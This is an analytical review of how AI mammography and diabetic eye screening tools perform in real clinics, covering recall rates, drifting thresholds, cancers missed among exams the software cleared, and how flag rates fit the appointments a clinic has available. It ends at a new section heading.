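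According to the published abstract, the recall rate "was not noninferior", a double negative that is easy to misread, and some reports have the result wrong. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, says that the increase was not statistically significant and met the non-inferiority criteria.

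The AI strategy recalled 222 more women and found 30 more cancers, so about 192 more women without cancer had to return for tests. The positive predictive value hardly changed because the extra recalls were about as likely as the others to end in a cancer diagnosis. This is a reasonable result for a screening programme, but much less favourable than MASAI's, where 83 extra recalls came with 76 more cancers.

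OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, which together imply 16 more invasive and 14 more in situ. Nearly half of the additional cancers were therefore in situ, and some of those might never have become invasive. But the AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small invasive tumours and of cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that it caught some dangerous cancers earlier.

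### Why radiologists recalled more women

Clearing exams can't raise the recall rate, because no woman whose exam is cleared is recalled. All 1,723 recalls came from the 11,384 exams that radiologists read with AI support, a recall rate of about 15% for those exams. The increase must therefore come from how radiologists read them.

An earlier study from the same unit supports this. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), which the MASAI team cited for its higher detection rate, reports that the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1% after the unit introduced AI support without triage, the same 0.7 percentage point increase as in AITIC.

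The unit's recall rule may have added to the effect. Elías-Cabot and colleagues explain that the programme recalls a woman if either reader asks for it, with no consensus meeting or arbitration. If a mark from the software persuades one radiologist, the woman is recalled even if the other sees nothing wrong.

Before the trial, the Córdoba team simulated AI triage on stored exams and predicted fewer recalls, but recalls rose by 15% in the trial. *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021) used 15,987 exams from 2015 and 2016. The software cleared the least suspicious exams, and the original readers' decisions stood for the rest, except that the software could also recall the most suspicious exams that the readers had passed. In the simulation, recalls fell by about 17%. Reading fell by about 72%, somewhat more than in the trial.

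The simulation used decisions that readers had made without AI support, so it could not measure the effect of that support. The team had recognised part of this problem, warning that a simulation could not show how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of exams (Ridley, 2021, *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?*).

### Recalls in other programmes

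AI doesn't always raise recall rates. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published from 2015 to 2025, so it doesn't include AITIC, which was published later. Six of those studies gave recall rates with and without AI.

| Programme | Recalls with AI relative to recalls without it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
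| US tomosynthesis practice | 0.79 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Danish programme | 0.80 | 0.74–0.85 |
| German programme | 0.97 | 0.94–1.02 |
| US tomosynthesis, comparison between sites | 1.00 | 0.80–1.30 |
| MASAI | 1.08 | 0.99–1.17 |
| Spanish programme | 1.13 | 1.02–1.26 |

The Spanish figure matches that of the earlier Córdoba study. The pooled recall ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.12, but this average is of little use to a service planning its clinics because recalls fell by a fifth in two programmes and rose by an eighth in another. AITIC's ratio of 1.15 is higher than any of the six pooled ratios.

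Ciurescu and colleagues think recalls depend more on where a programme sets its threshold and how it handles disagreements than on the algorithm. The Córdoba results fit this view, since recalls rose less with Transpara in Malmö, where difficult exams could go to a consensus meeting. But the evidence is weak. Most of the studies were not randomised, and several compared a programme before and after it adopted AI, when recalls could have changed for other reasons. The reviewers themselves rate the certainty of the recall evidence as very low.

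They also don't calculate an average workload saving, because it depends on the chosen threshold. The studies they list report reductions from 38% to 63%. Programmes have less control over recalls than over workload, because recalls also depend on what radiologists decide about the exams they receive.

Adding a consensus meeting in Córdoba might reduce recalls without using more radiologist time. Hovda and colleagues assumed that in Norway a meeting takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time per exam and assessing a recalled woman takes an hour. At those rates, meetings would save more time than they used if they dismissed more than about 21% of the exams sent to them. Norwegian meetings dismiss more than half, although many of those exams looked only slightly suspicious and were probably easier to dismiss. Some of the women not recalled after a meeting would have cancer, so the service would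 also have to count the cancers missed this way.

### Less reading, more work in the clinic

The AI strategy saved 39,834 readings and added 222 recalls, or about 180 readings saved for each extra recall. If a reading takes one minute and a recall takes one hour, the strategy would save 664 hours of reading and add 222 hours of assessment. Radiologists' total screening time would fall by 17%, from about 2,540 hours to about 2,100, even though the number of readings fell by 64%.

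According to the registry entry, the team originally planned to measure workload in time, by timing 500 readings under each strategy and multiplying the average by the number of readings. The published workload figure is only a count of readings, as in MASAI.

An hour of assessment also requires more from a hospital than an hour of reading. A radiologist can read screening images whenever there is a gap in the day, but an assessment requires the woman, a room, equipment and staff at the same time. According to Elías-Cabot and colleagues, a recalled woman in Córdoba may have tests including further mammograms, ultrasound, contrast mammography and MRI, followed by a needle biopsy if the finding remains suspicious. Much of this work is done by people other than the radiologists whose reading time the software has saved.

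Over the 22 months of the trial, the AI strategy would have cut an average of about 420 readings a week and raised recalls from about 16 to 18 a week. The effect of two more recalls a week depends on how full the clinic already is. If it can assess 20 women a week, the mean time from recall to completed assessment would double in the simple queue model for a single reviewer, from a quarter of a week to half a week. Women with cancer would wait longer too, unless the clinic put the most suspicious cases first, added appointments or limited recalls to the places available.

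### Different results for 2D mammography and tomosynthesis

In the trial, 17,333 women had ordinary two-dimensional (2D) mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer turns them into images of thin slices of the breast. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read because the radiologist has more images to examine. The Córdoba team's 2021 simulation estimated that double reading 15,987 exams would take 222 hours with 2D images and 568 hours with tomosynthesis, or 25 and 64 seconds per reading.

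Combining those times with the trial's results for each type of image gives an estimate of where the AI strategy saved work. The estimate again assumes that each recall takes an hour.

| Change under the AI strategy (estimated) | 2D mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found | about 28 more | about 2 more |
| Women recalled | about 225 more | little change |
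| Reading time | 150 hours less | 325 hours less |
| Assessment time | 225 hours more | little change |

Nearly all the additional cancers and recalls came from 2D mammography. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* therefore wrongly describes the results as consistent across both types of image.

On this estimate, the AI strategy removed 62% of the readings of 2D mammograms but still added a net 75 hours or so to radiologists' work. The hours added and saved would be equal if each reading took about 38 seconds, and at a minute per reading the strategy would save 134 hours. The result is sensitive to these assumptions, and the added hours helped find about 28 more cancers. But a service that adopts AI mainly to save radiologists' time may not save any if it already reads 2D images quickly.

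For tomosynthesis, the saving was large and detection stayed about the same. It would be risky to conclude that tomosynthesis prevents extra recalls, because the unit's earlier study of AI support found the reverse of the pattern in AITIC. In that study, recalls rose by 0.8 percentage points with tomosynthesis and by 0.4 points with 2D images, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance. The software also cleared some cancers, which the stable detection rate does not show.

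### Eleven cancers in the cleared exams

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of them, and double reading alone found 24. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams that the software cleared without a radiologist reading them. The other 13, just over half, were in exams that radiologists read with AI support without recalling the woman.

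*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The first figure excludes the 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using AI. A fair comparison would include them, giving 24 missed cancers with AI and 54 without, which still favours the AI strategy.

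The 11 cancers amount to 0.55 per 1,000 cleared exams. Nine were in tomosynthesis exams, where the rate was about one per 1,000. The rate for 2D mammograms was about 0.2 per 1,000, close to what a single radiologist found among exams with the same scores in MASAI. These rates are uncertain because they are based on so few cancers, but the difference is large enough for a service that uses tomosynthesis to check its own results before relying on the overall rate. The Córdoba team also called for more research on how AI performs with tomosynthesis.

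A small local check could still mislead. In the unit's earlier study, the software rated 7,917 exams as low risk, and only one contained a cancer that the radiologists found. At that rate, the cleared exams in AITIC would have contained two or three such cancers instead of 11. The gap could be due to chance, or radiologists in the earlier study, who could see the software's findings, may have looked less carefully when it had marked nothing.

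ScreenPoint Medical also reports that 91% of the cancers in cleared exams, or ten of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. Most were subtle. If the service had kept one reader for these exams, as MASAI did, that reader would probably have found about six of the 11 but would have had to read 19,917 exams, more than 3,000 for each cancer found. A programme might reasonably decide to use that time elsewhere, but it would be choosing to miss some cancers that a radiologist could have found.

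The team knows about these 11 cancers only because radiologists also read the exams that the software cleared. If nobody had read those exams, the 11 women would have received normal results, and their cancers would have been found through symptoms, at the next screen two years later, or not at all. A radiologist who checked a random tenth of the cleared exams would expect to see about one of the 11.

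The figure also excludes cancers that both strategies missed. The paired design could not compare interval cancers, because a woman recalled under either strategy had her cancer diagnosed and treated. In the Johns Hopkins data, radiologists found nine cancers at screening among 14,984 exams that the software rated as low risk, or 0.6 per 1,000. Another eight women with low scores were diagnosed with cancer within the following year, which nearly doubles the count. Radiologists had read those eight exams too, so having the software clear them would not have caused the misses. But a service that counts only the cancers radiologists find would underestimate how many cancers its software clears.

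The trial also did not test the long-term effects on staff. Radiologists in the AI strategy found a cancer in one of every 50 exams they read, compared with one in 158 under double reading, and they knew that colleagues were also reading the cleared exams. Without those colleagues, the software would be the only check on an unread image. The Córdoba team, quoted by Radiology Business, says that such a service would first need automated control of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. The software would also need a different certificate, since US clearance and European certification cover Transpara only as an aid to a physician who reads the exam, according to ScreenPoint Medical.

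## From stored images to working clinics in British breast screening

In Córdoba, recalls fell in the simulation but rose in the trial. Two British studies published in March 2026 show other ways working clinics differ from stored images. A team from Google and several NHS organisations tested the company's mammography AI on stored images, then ran it in London clinics without showing anyone the results, and there it flagged far more women than planned. In Aberdeen, the GEMINI study used another product live as an extra reader and modelled other uses of it on the same women.

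### Google's system on 115,973 stored exams

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers women aged 50 to 70 who attended five NHS services, mostly in 2015 or 2016. The team counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. The original screening found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 were interval cancers, and the next screen found the remaining 789. Because the count includes these later cancers, sensitivity is low for both humans and software.

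| Stored exams | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women flagged | Cancers flagged per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 43.7% | 95.2% | 5.5% | 7.5 |
| AI | 54.1% | 94.3% | 6.5% | 9.3 |

The AI's sensitivity was significantly higher than the first reader's, and its specificity was non-inferior with a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, because software that raised about twice as many false alarms as the first reader could still have passed. The AI raised about a fifth more false alarms than the first reader.

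The team then modelled a service in which the AI replaces the second reader. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. An arbitration reading takes longer, so the team counted each as five ordinary readings. On that basis, the extra arbitrations used up a fifth of the time saved, and total reading time fell by 32%.

The model also showed an 18% increase in cancers detected. This figure counts cancers that would have gone to arbitration or assessment, including any that a panel might then have dismissed.

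### Too many flags in London

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the software on 9,266 new exams at 12 sites in two of the five services. Readers worked as usual and never saw its output. The software returned results a median of 18 minutes after screening, while the first human reading took two days. But it flagged far too many exams.

| Silent running | Threshold | Flagged by AI | Flagged by first reader |
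|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | Original | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1 | Reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | Original | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2 | Reset | 10.0% | 4.7% |

At the original thresholds, the software flagged about 440 of 3,678 women, compared with about 175 for the first readers. If it had been the second reader, most of the additional cases would have gone to arbitration.

The fault lay in the threshold; the software could still tell cancers from normal breasts as well as before. On both the old and the new images, it had a 98% chance of giving a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen breast without it, counting only cancers found at screening.

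### How a threshold goes wrong, and how to reset it

Suppose a service scores 10,000 old exams from 0 to 100 and wants the software to flag 600 of them. It sets the threshold at 80 because 600 exams score 80 or more. Later it buys a new X-ray machine, whose images raise every score by five points. Another 550 exams that would have scored 75 to 79 now score 80 to 84, so the software flags 1,150 women instead of 600. The exams are still in the same order, so any measure of accuracy that depends only on the order stays the same.

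To recalibrate, the service collects the scores from a few weeks of new exams and finds the score that 6% of them reach, which is 85 in this example. The service then moves the threshold to that score without changing the AI model.

The shift in London had several causes. The team had tuned the thresholds on images about eight years older than the new ones, and the services had since changed some of their machines. There were already signs of this problem in the stored exams, where the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Human readers had also become more specific, which widened the gap between them and the software.

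After about two weeks, the Google team reset the thresholds. It aimed to keep the AI's flag rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and predicted arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. Service 1 narrowly met the first target. At Service 2, the AI's flag rate was still more than five points above the first reader's, so the thresholds there would have needed at least one more adjustment.

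The team used flag rates because cancer diagnoses were not yet available. The 1,358 exams from service 1 were enough to estimate the flag rate to within about two percentage points, but the whole exercise included only 73 cancers, too few for a firm estimate of sensitivity.

In the invented example, every score rose by the same amount. But if the new machine raised the scores of healthy women by five points and those of women with cancer by only two, a threshold of 85 would produce roughly the right number of flags but miss more cancers than before. The service might not find out until the interval cancers appeared.

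A fall in the share of exams flagged is more dangerous than a rise because it looks like an improvement. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another company's product on 22,673 stored Swiss exams from three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three makes, it flagged 23.5% of exams from Siemens machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. The software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, compared with four of 82 on the other two makes.

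Setting a separate threshold for each make of machine cut the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 12.7%. The software still missed eight of the 33 cancers imaged on Philips machines, and Blum and colleagues suggest that services may have to stop using AI on some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, so results on new exams would probably be somewhat worse.

### GEMINI, part live and part modelled

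De Vries and colleagues ran GEMINI in the Aberdeen screening service between February and October 2023. The 10,889 women in the analysis had routine double reading, in which the readers did not see the AI's results. If the readers decided against recall but the AI had flagged the exam, two or three senior readers reviewed the images again with the AI's marks on them.

The software flagged 1,345 such exams. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found. These results come from live screening, in which the recalled women returned for tests and received diagnoses.

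The team also used the stored AI opinions to model what would have happened if the software had replaced some second readings.

| Use of the AI | Evidence | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of exams only the AI flagged | Live | 11 more (+10.4%) | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Modelled | 1 missed | −5.8% | −44% |
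| AI replaces the second reader only when both it and the first reader advise no recall | Modelled | None missed | −12.2% | −37% |
| The "no recall" rule plus the extra review | Part modelled, part live | 11 more (+10.4%) | −0.8% | −31% |

De Vries and colleagues call the two rules they modelled triage, but both require a human to read an exam before it is cleared. The "no recall" rule reduces recalls because second readers can no longer flag exams that the first reader and the AI both passed. Some of those flags led to recalls of healthy women, and none led to a cancer being found.

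"None missed" refers only to the 106 cancers that routine reading found. With so few cancers, the true loss could still be about 3%, and the difference between one missed cancer and none may be due to chance. The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet complete. The modelled rows also assume, as CoDoC's simulation did, that readers would make the same decisions in the new arrangement.

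The live workload figure of 6% assumes one reviewer for each extra exam, but two or three took part. When all of them are counted, the extra review added roughly 12% to 18% to the number of readings. For the combined arrangement in the last row, the team gives a saving of 31% with one reviewer, 25% with two and 19% with three. However, about nine in ten reviews took a minute or less.

Other problems arose that a simulation on a tidy dataset would not have revealed. An old IT system logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. The software could not read another 1,260 exams, about a tenth of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. If a service kept double reading for that tenth, the modelled saving of 37% would fall to about 33% across all women.

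The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software before GEMINI started, but the team had no time to do so and could not have obtained the approvals. The team instead used thresholds from an earlier study at the same site, and the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in that study. The service paused all changes to its X-ray machines and their software during GEMINI, which probably kept the shift small, but a service could hardly maintain such a pause for years.

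### When the panel overrules the AI

In GEMINI, the senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 exams that only the AI had flagged. In just over half of those they dismissed, they saw no notable change from the woman's previous mammogram, which the software could not use. Google's system cannot use earlier mammograms either. On the stored exams, it did best at women's first screens, when human readers also have no earlier images. It flagged 7.1% of women at those screens, compared with 11.8% for the first readers.

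Dismissing so many flags protects healthy women but may miss some cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured both effects with Google's system. They used stored exams from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the original first and second readers' opinions with the first reader's opinion plus the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated all 8,732 cases that the centres' rules would have sent to a panel.

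| Cancers flagged | Two human readers: before panel | Two human readers: after panel | Human and AI: before panel | Human and AI: after panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Found later (371) | 51 | 21 | 124 | 31 |

Before arbitration, the human and AI together had flagged 73 more of the later cancers than two humans had, but arbitration cut that lead to ten. The totals were 356 cancers with AI and 347 without it, a difference of under 3% that was not statistically significant. Most of the 18% gain in the Google simulation therefore depended on panels accepting recalls that real readers rejected.

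The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. The software had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else in only 24 of those cases. In 36 cases it had marked the wrong place, so the panel was right to see nothing suspicious there even though the woman had cancer. Readers thought the software was unreliable when earlier images were available and too ready to flag calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

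The same panels correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. If they had accepted every AI recall, they would have kept the 93 cancers but recalled about 25 more healthy women for each one. Some of the 93 might still have gone undiagnosed, because an assessment clinic can't always confirm a cancer that becomes obvious only three years later.

### Why disagreements create work

The number of arbitrations the AI added depended heavily on each centre's arbitration rule. The first centre sent only disagreements to the panel. The AI flagged many exams that the first reader had passed, and each of these counted as a disagreement, so arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%). The second centre already sent the panel every exam that either reader had flagged, and its readers flagged more exams to begin with. Arbitrations there rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%).

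Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, again counting an arbitration as five readings. The saving in ordinary readings was the same at both. A service estimating how much time an AI reader will save therefore needs to consider its own arbitration rule as well as the software's accuracy. It could raise the software's threshold to reduce disagreements, but it would then miss some of the cancers that only the AI flags.

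This experiment came closer to practice than a simulation that reuses old panel decisions, but the readers arbitrated outside working hours and their decisions affected no patients. Only one reader had used AI before. With experience and feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer, readers might learn when to trust the software or become quicker to dismiss it.

### A trial of both arrangements

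The randomised trial EDITH is now testing these arrangements in working clinics. Zhang (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that the trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and should eventually include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. According to the ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each clinic day is randomly assigned to double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI triage that decides whether an exam gets one or two readers. At least one human reads every exam, and humans settle all disagreements.

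The design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier studies. The researchers will measure arbitrations and readers' behaviour directly, and women whose exams the AI cannot read will still count in their assigned group. They will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000 women. The Google study's five-point margin for specificity allowed about 50 extra false alarms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The first analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, and the interval cancer results will take longer.

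## Flagging no more patients than the clinic can see

The EDITH researchers set a limit on extra recalls, but a service can also start from its available appointments and work out how many patients its software may flag. A hospital in San Francisco did this with Mirai, a free, open-source AI model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. The team ran Mirai on more than 114,000 archived mammograms, chose a threshold that would flag only as many women as the diagnostic service could handle, and offered flagged women faster tests. Without such a limit, flagged patients can use up appointments that other patients need, and extra recalls like those in AITIC can have the same effect.

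### Same-day tests in San Francisco

*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme at a safety-net hospital, where 92% of patients had public insurance or none. Radiologists there usually read mammograms after the women have gone home, so a woman who needs more images has to come back another day, and a biopsy usually means a third visit. The hospital screened about 31 women a day but normally added no more than two same-day diagnostic exams, so it could not offer them to everyone.

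Mirai scores each woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. The team set the threshold to flag the top 10% of scores. From December 2024 to June 2025, Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%. Radiologists still read every mammogram, without seeing the scores or any marks on the images.

On one or two days a week, when a research coordinator was available, the team offered flagged women an immediate reading. If the radiologist wanted more images, the women could have them the same day if the schedule allowed. The 410 women whom Mirai flagged on the other days served as a comparison group, and nobody told them or the radiologists about the flags.

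On days when the fast route was available, Mirai flagged 115 women, and 100 of them took part. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) wrongly implies that the hospital offered the fast route to all 525 women.

| Median time from screening | Fast route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| To the result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| To the end of diagnostic imaging | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
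| To a biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |
| To a biopsy, women with cancer only | 6 days | 74 days |

Radiologists recalled 31 of the 100 women for more images, and 26 had them the same day. Four others came back within 12 days and one never returned. Most of the time saved came from a shorter wait for imaging. Only two women had a biopsy on the day of their screening, so the others who needed one had to return.

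Six of the 100 women had cancer, which matches the rate of about 60 per 1,000 the team had estimated from the archive. Among all 525 flagged women, screening found 17 cancers, or about 32 per 1,000, so the close match among the 100 may be luck.

The difference in waiting times is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The last row of the table compares only six women with ten. The team did not choose the days at random. The women on the fast route had all agreed to take part, while the comparison group included some who might have refused. The hospital hired no extra clinical staff, but it relied on a research coordinator to find the women and tell them their results.

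The fast route may also have led radiologists to recall more women. They recalled 31% of the women on it, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on other days. At the lower rate, they would have recalled about nine fewer women. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to request extra images when they knew a woman was at high risk and still in the building.

### The women whom Mirai did not flag

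Screening found 25 cancers during the study, and eight were in women Mirai had not flagged. Those women would have waited as usual even if the fast route had run every day. With so few cases, the share of cancers that Mirai flags could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%.

Radiologists still read every mammogram with a low score, and they found these eight women's cancers, so the software's error delayed the diagnoses but did not prevent them. On days when the fast route was running, recalled women without a flag waited a median of 37 days to complete diagnostic imaging, while a flagged woman who did not have cancer could find out in little more than an hour.

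The fast route did not noticeably lengthen the wait for other women. Unflagged women waited a median of 40 days for imaging on days without it, slightly longer than on days with it. Their waits for results and biopsies did not differ significantly either. However, the fast route used only about one diagnostic exam a day, and a scheme that ran every day might take more appointments from other patients. The study could also easily have missed a small delay because waits varied so much: a quarter were under 16 days and a quarter were over 74.

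The hospital could have reached more of the eight women by lowering the threshold, but it would have needed more appointments. Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence*, ran into this problem in a randomised trial of a similar scheme with another AI system. According to Chung and colleagues, the team set a threshold to flag 14% of women, but it flagged 29% in the clinic. The software flagged everyone who turned out to have cancer, though it took about 44 immediate readings to speed up care for one woman with cancer, compared with about 17 in San Francisco. Of the recalled women, 73% had their imaging the same day, compared with 84% in San Francisco.

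A clinic with very few free appointments could set a much stricter threshold. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports a test of two products on 3,468 stored exams. The 2% of exams with the highest scores contained half of the 20 cancers that screening had found. At that threshold, a clinic would read about 70 exams immediately to speed up care for ten women. However, this estimate is based on very few cancers, and nobody has yet tried the approach with patients waiting.

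### From weekly appointments to a flag rate

A service can calculate the largest share of patients it can flag from three numbers:

*highest flag rate = appointments per week / (people screened per week × share of flagged people who need an appointment)*

The San Francisco hospital sees 31 women a day, or 155 a week. Suppose it can provide five same-day exams a week, the middle of its usual range, and 31% of flagged women need one. It can then flag at most 5 / (155 × 0.31), or about 10%, of the women it sees, which is the share the team chose. If only 21.5% of flagged women needed an exam, the hospital could flag 15%.

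These are averages, and demand varies from day to day. At the actual flag rate of 12.7%, the hospital would need about 1.2 same-day exams a day, but chance alone would raise that above two on roughly one day in eight. As with the queues for reviewers, a service that plans to fill every appointment will soon have long waits.

In eye screening, every flagged patient may need a specialist, so specificity affects demand for appointments more directly. In a hypothetical district, clinics screen 1,000 people with diabetes a week, and the eye hospital has 100 weekly appointments for referrals. The hospital plans to fill 90 and keep 10 for busy weeks. If every flagged patient attends, the highest flag rate that fits this plan is 90 / 1,000, or 9%.

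Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people have eye disease that needs a specialist, and the software detects 90% of them. Those 45 people take 45 appointments, which leaves 45 for false alarms among the other 950. The software therefore needs a specificity of at least 95.3%.

| Specificity (invented) | People with disease flagged | False alarms | Flag rate | People added to the backlog each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
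| 98% | 45 | 19 | 6.4% | 0 |
| 96% | 45 | 38 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 92% | 45 | 76 | 12.1% | 21 |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 14.0% | 40 |

At 90% specificity, 1,040 people would be waiting after half a year, even if the hospital filled all 100 appointments every week. Newly referred patients, including those at risk of losing their sight, would wait more than ten weeks unless the hospital saw the most urgent cases first.

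Photographs that the software can't read use up appointments even faster. At 96% specificity, the district would exceed its planned 90 appointments if it also referred just 1% of people because of poor photographs. Real clinics have had far more unreadable photographs than that. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis*, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested software in an American primary care clinic, and 29.4% of 180 patients had inconclusive results. The clinic referred about half of the patients to an eye specialist, mostly because their results were inconclusive.

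### How rejected photographs sent Thai patients to specialists

Google had the same problem when it began testing its eye screening software in Thailand in 2018. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. Thailand had 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Half of the ophthalmologists worked in Bangkok, and most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

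Before the software arrived, a nurse assessed each patient's photographs and sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Most nurses felt comfortable judging whether a patient had the disease, but their skill varied.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the fieldwork, reports that the software gave nurses an answer during the visit. They could identify a positive result with confidence and refer the patient sooner, without waiting for a specialist to review the photographs. But lighting differed between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The software rejected some of these as ungradable, though a clinician used to local conditions might still have been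 able to read them. Beede notes that such disagreements can be frustrating.

Under the original rules, an ungradable photograph led to an automatic referral, so some patients faced a long journey and a day off work even though nobody had seen any sign of disease. During the study, the team changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed the rejected photographs and the patients' records before deciding whether to refer them. This review took some time, but presumably much less than an appointment.

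A larger study shows that specificity alone is a poor guide to the number of referrals. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists who checked every image as a precaution had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

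Despite this accuracy, the sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. At a specificity of 95.4%, at most about 350 of these could have been false alarms for sight-threatening disease. The other 2,000 or so had eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. Many may have needed a specialist, but a hospital that planned its appointments from the specificity figure would have had far too few.

Four Thai centres tried a different way to use limited appointments. In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, they gave patients with mild or no disease their next screening in order of predicted risk, highest first, as in San Francisco. Reordering the list did not in itself add any appointments.

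### Eye screening since 2025

In February 2025, Google announced that its Thai licensing partner, Perceptra, would support about a million free screenings over ten years. In Wang (2025), *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, Google says its model had already supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu alone. If both figures are right, relatively few of the screenings had taken place in Thailand. Google said its partners would still need local regulatory approval. It planned for Perceptra to work with the Thai health ministry to bring the model into public hospitals.

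In November 2026, Thailand's health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes developing AI eye screening, to raise the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million, according to Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026). If clinics referred 31.5% of those 4 million, the rate in the earlier study, they would send 1.26 million people to specialists, or 840 for each of the 1,500 ophthalmologists counted in 2019. Better photographs and specialist review of rejected images should reduce referrals, but the programme's managers would need to know by how much before they doubled screening.

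Chotcomwongse and colleagues (2025) still had problems with poor photographs in a more recent Thai study of Google's software. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that 58.3% of that study's images were ungradable. Partway through the study, the clinics began dilating patients' pupils to let more light into the camera. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) still lists image quality and referral capacity among the main constraints on AI eye screening. A planned Thai comparison of AI and human screening with 34,500 participants, described in Veeva's *Expansion of integrated AI solution for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand*, could provide better local figures.

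AI screening also seems to make patients more likely to keep their specialist appointments. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, though they rated the evidence as low-certainty. Several programmes added reminders or phone calls at the same time, so the software may not explain the whole increase. A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of speed. It found that 51.5% of patients who heard the AI's result immediately attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited three to five days for a human grader's result.

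The gain was larger in a Tanzanian trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, described in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Among patients who needed a referral, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. At those rates, 100 referrals would fill about 36 appointments instead of 18. A hospital that had set its flag rate expecting most patients to stay away would have to find the extra appointments or flag fewer people.

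## The German system certified to report normal mammograms alone

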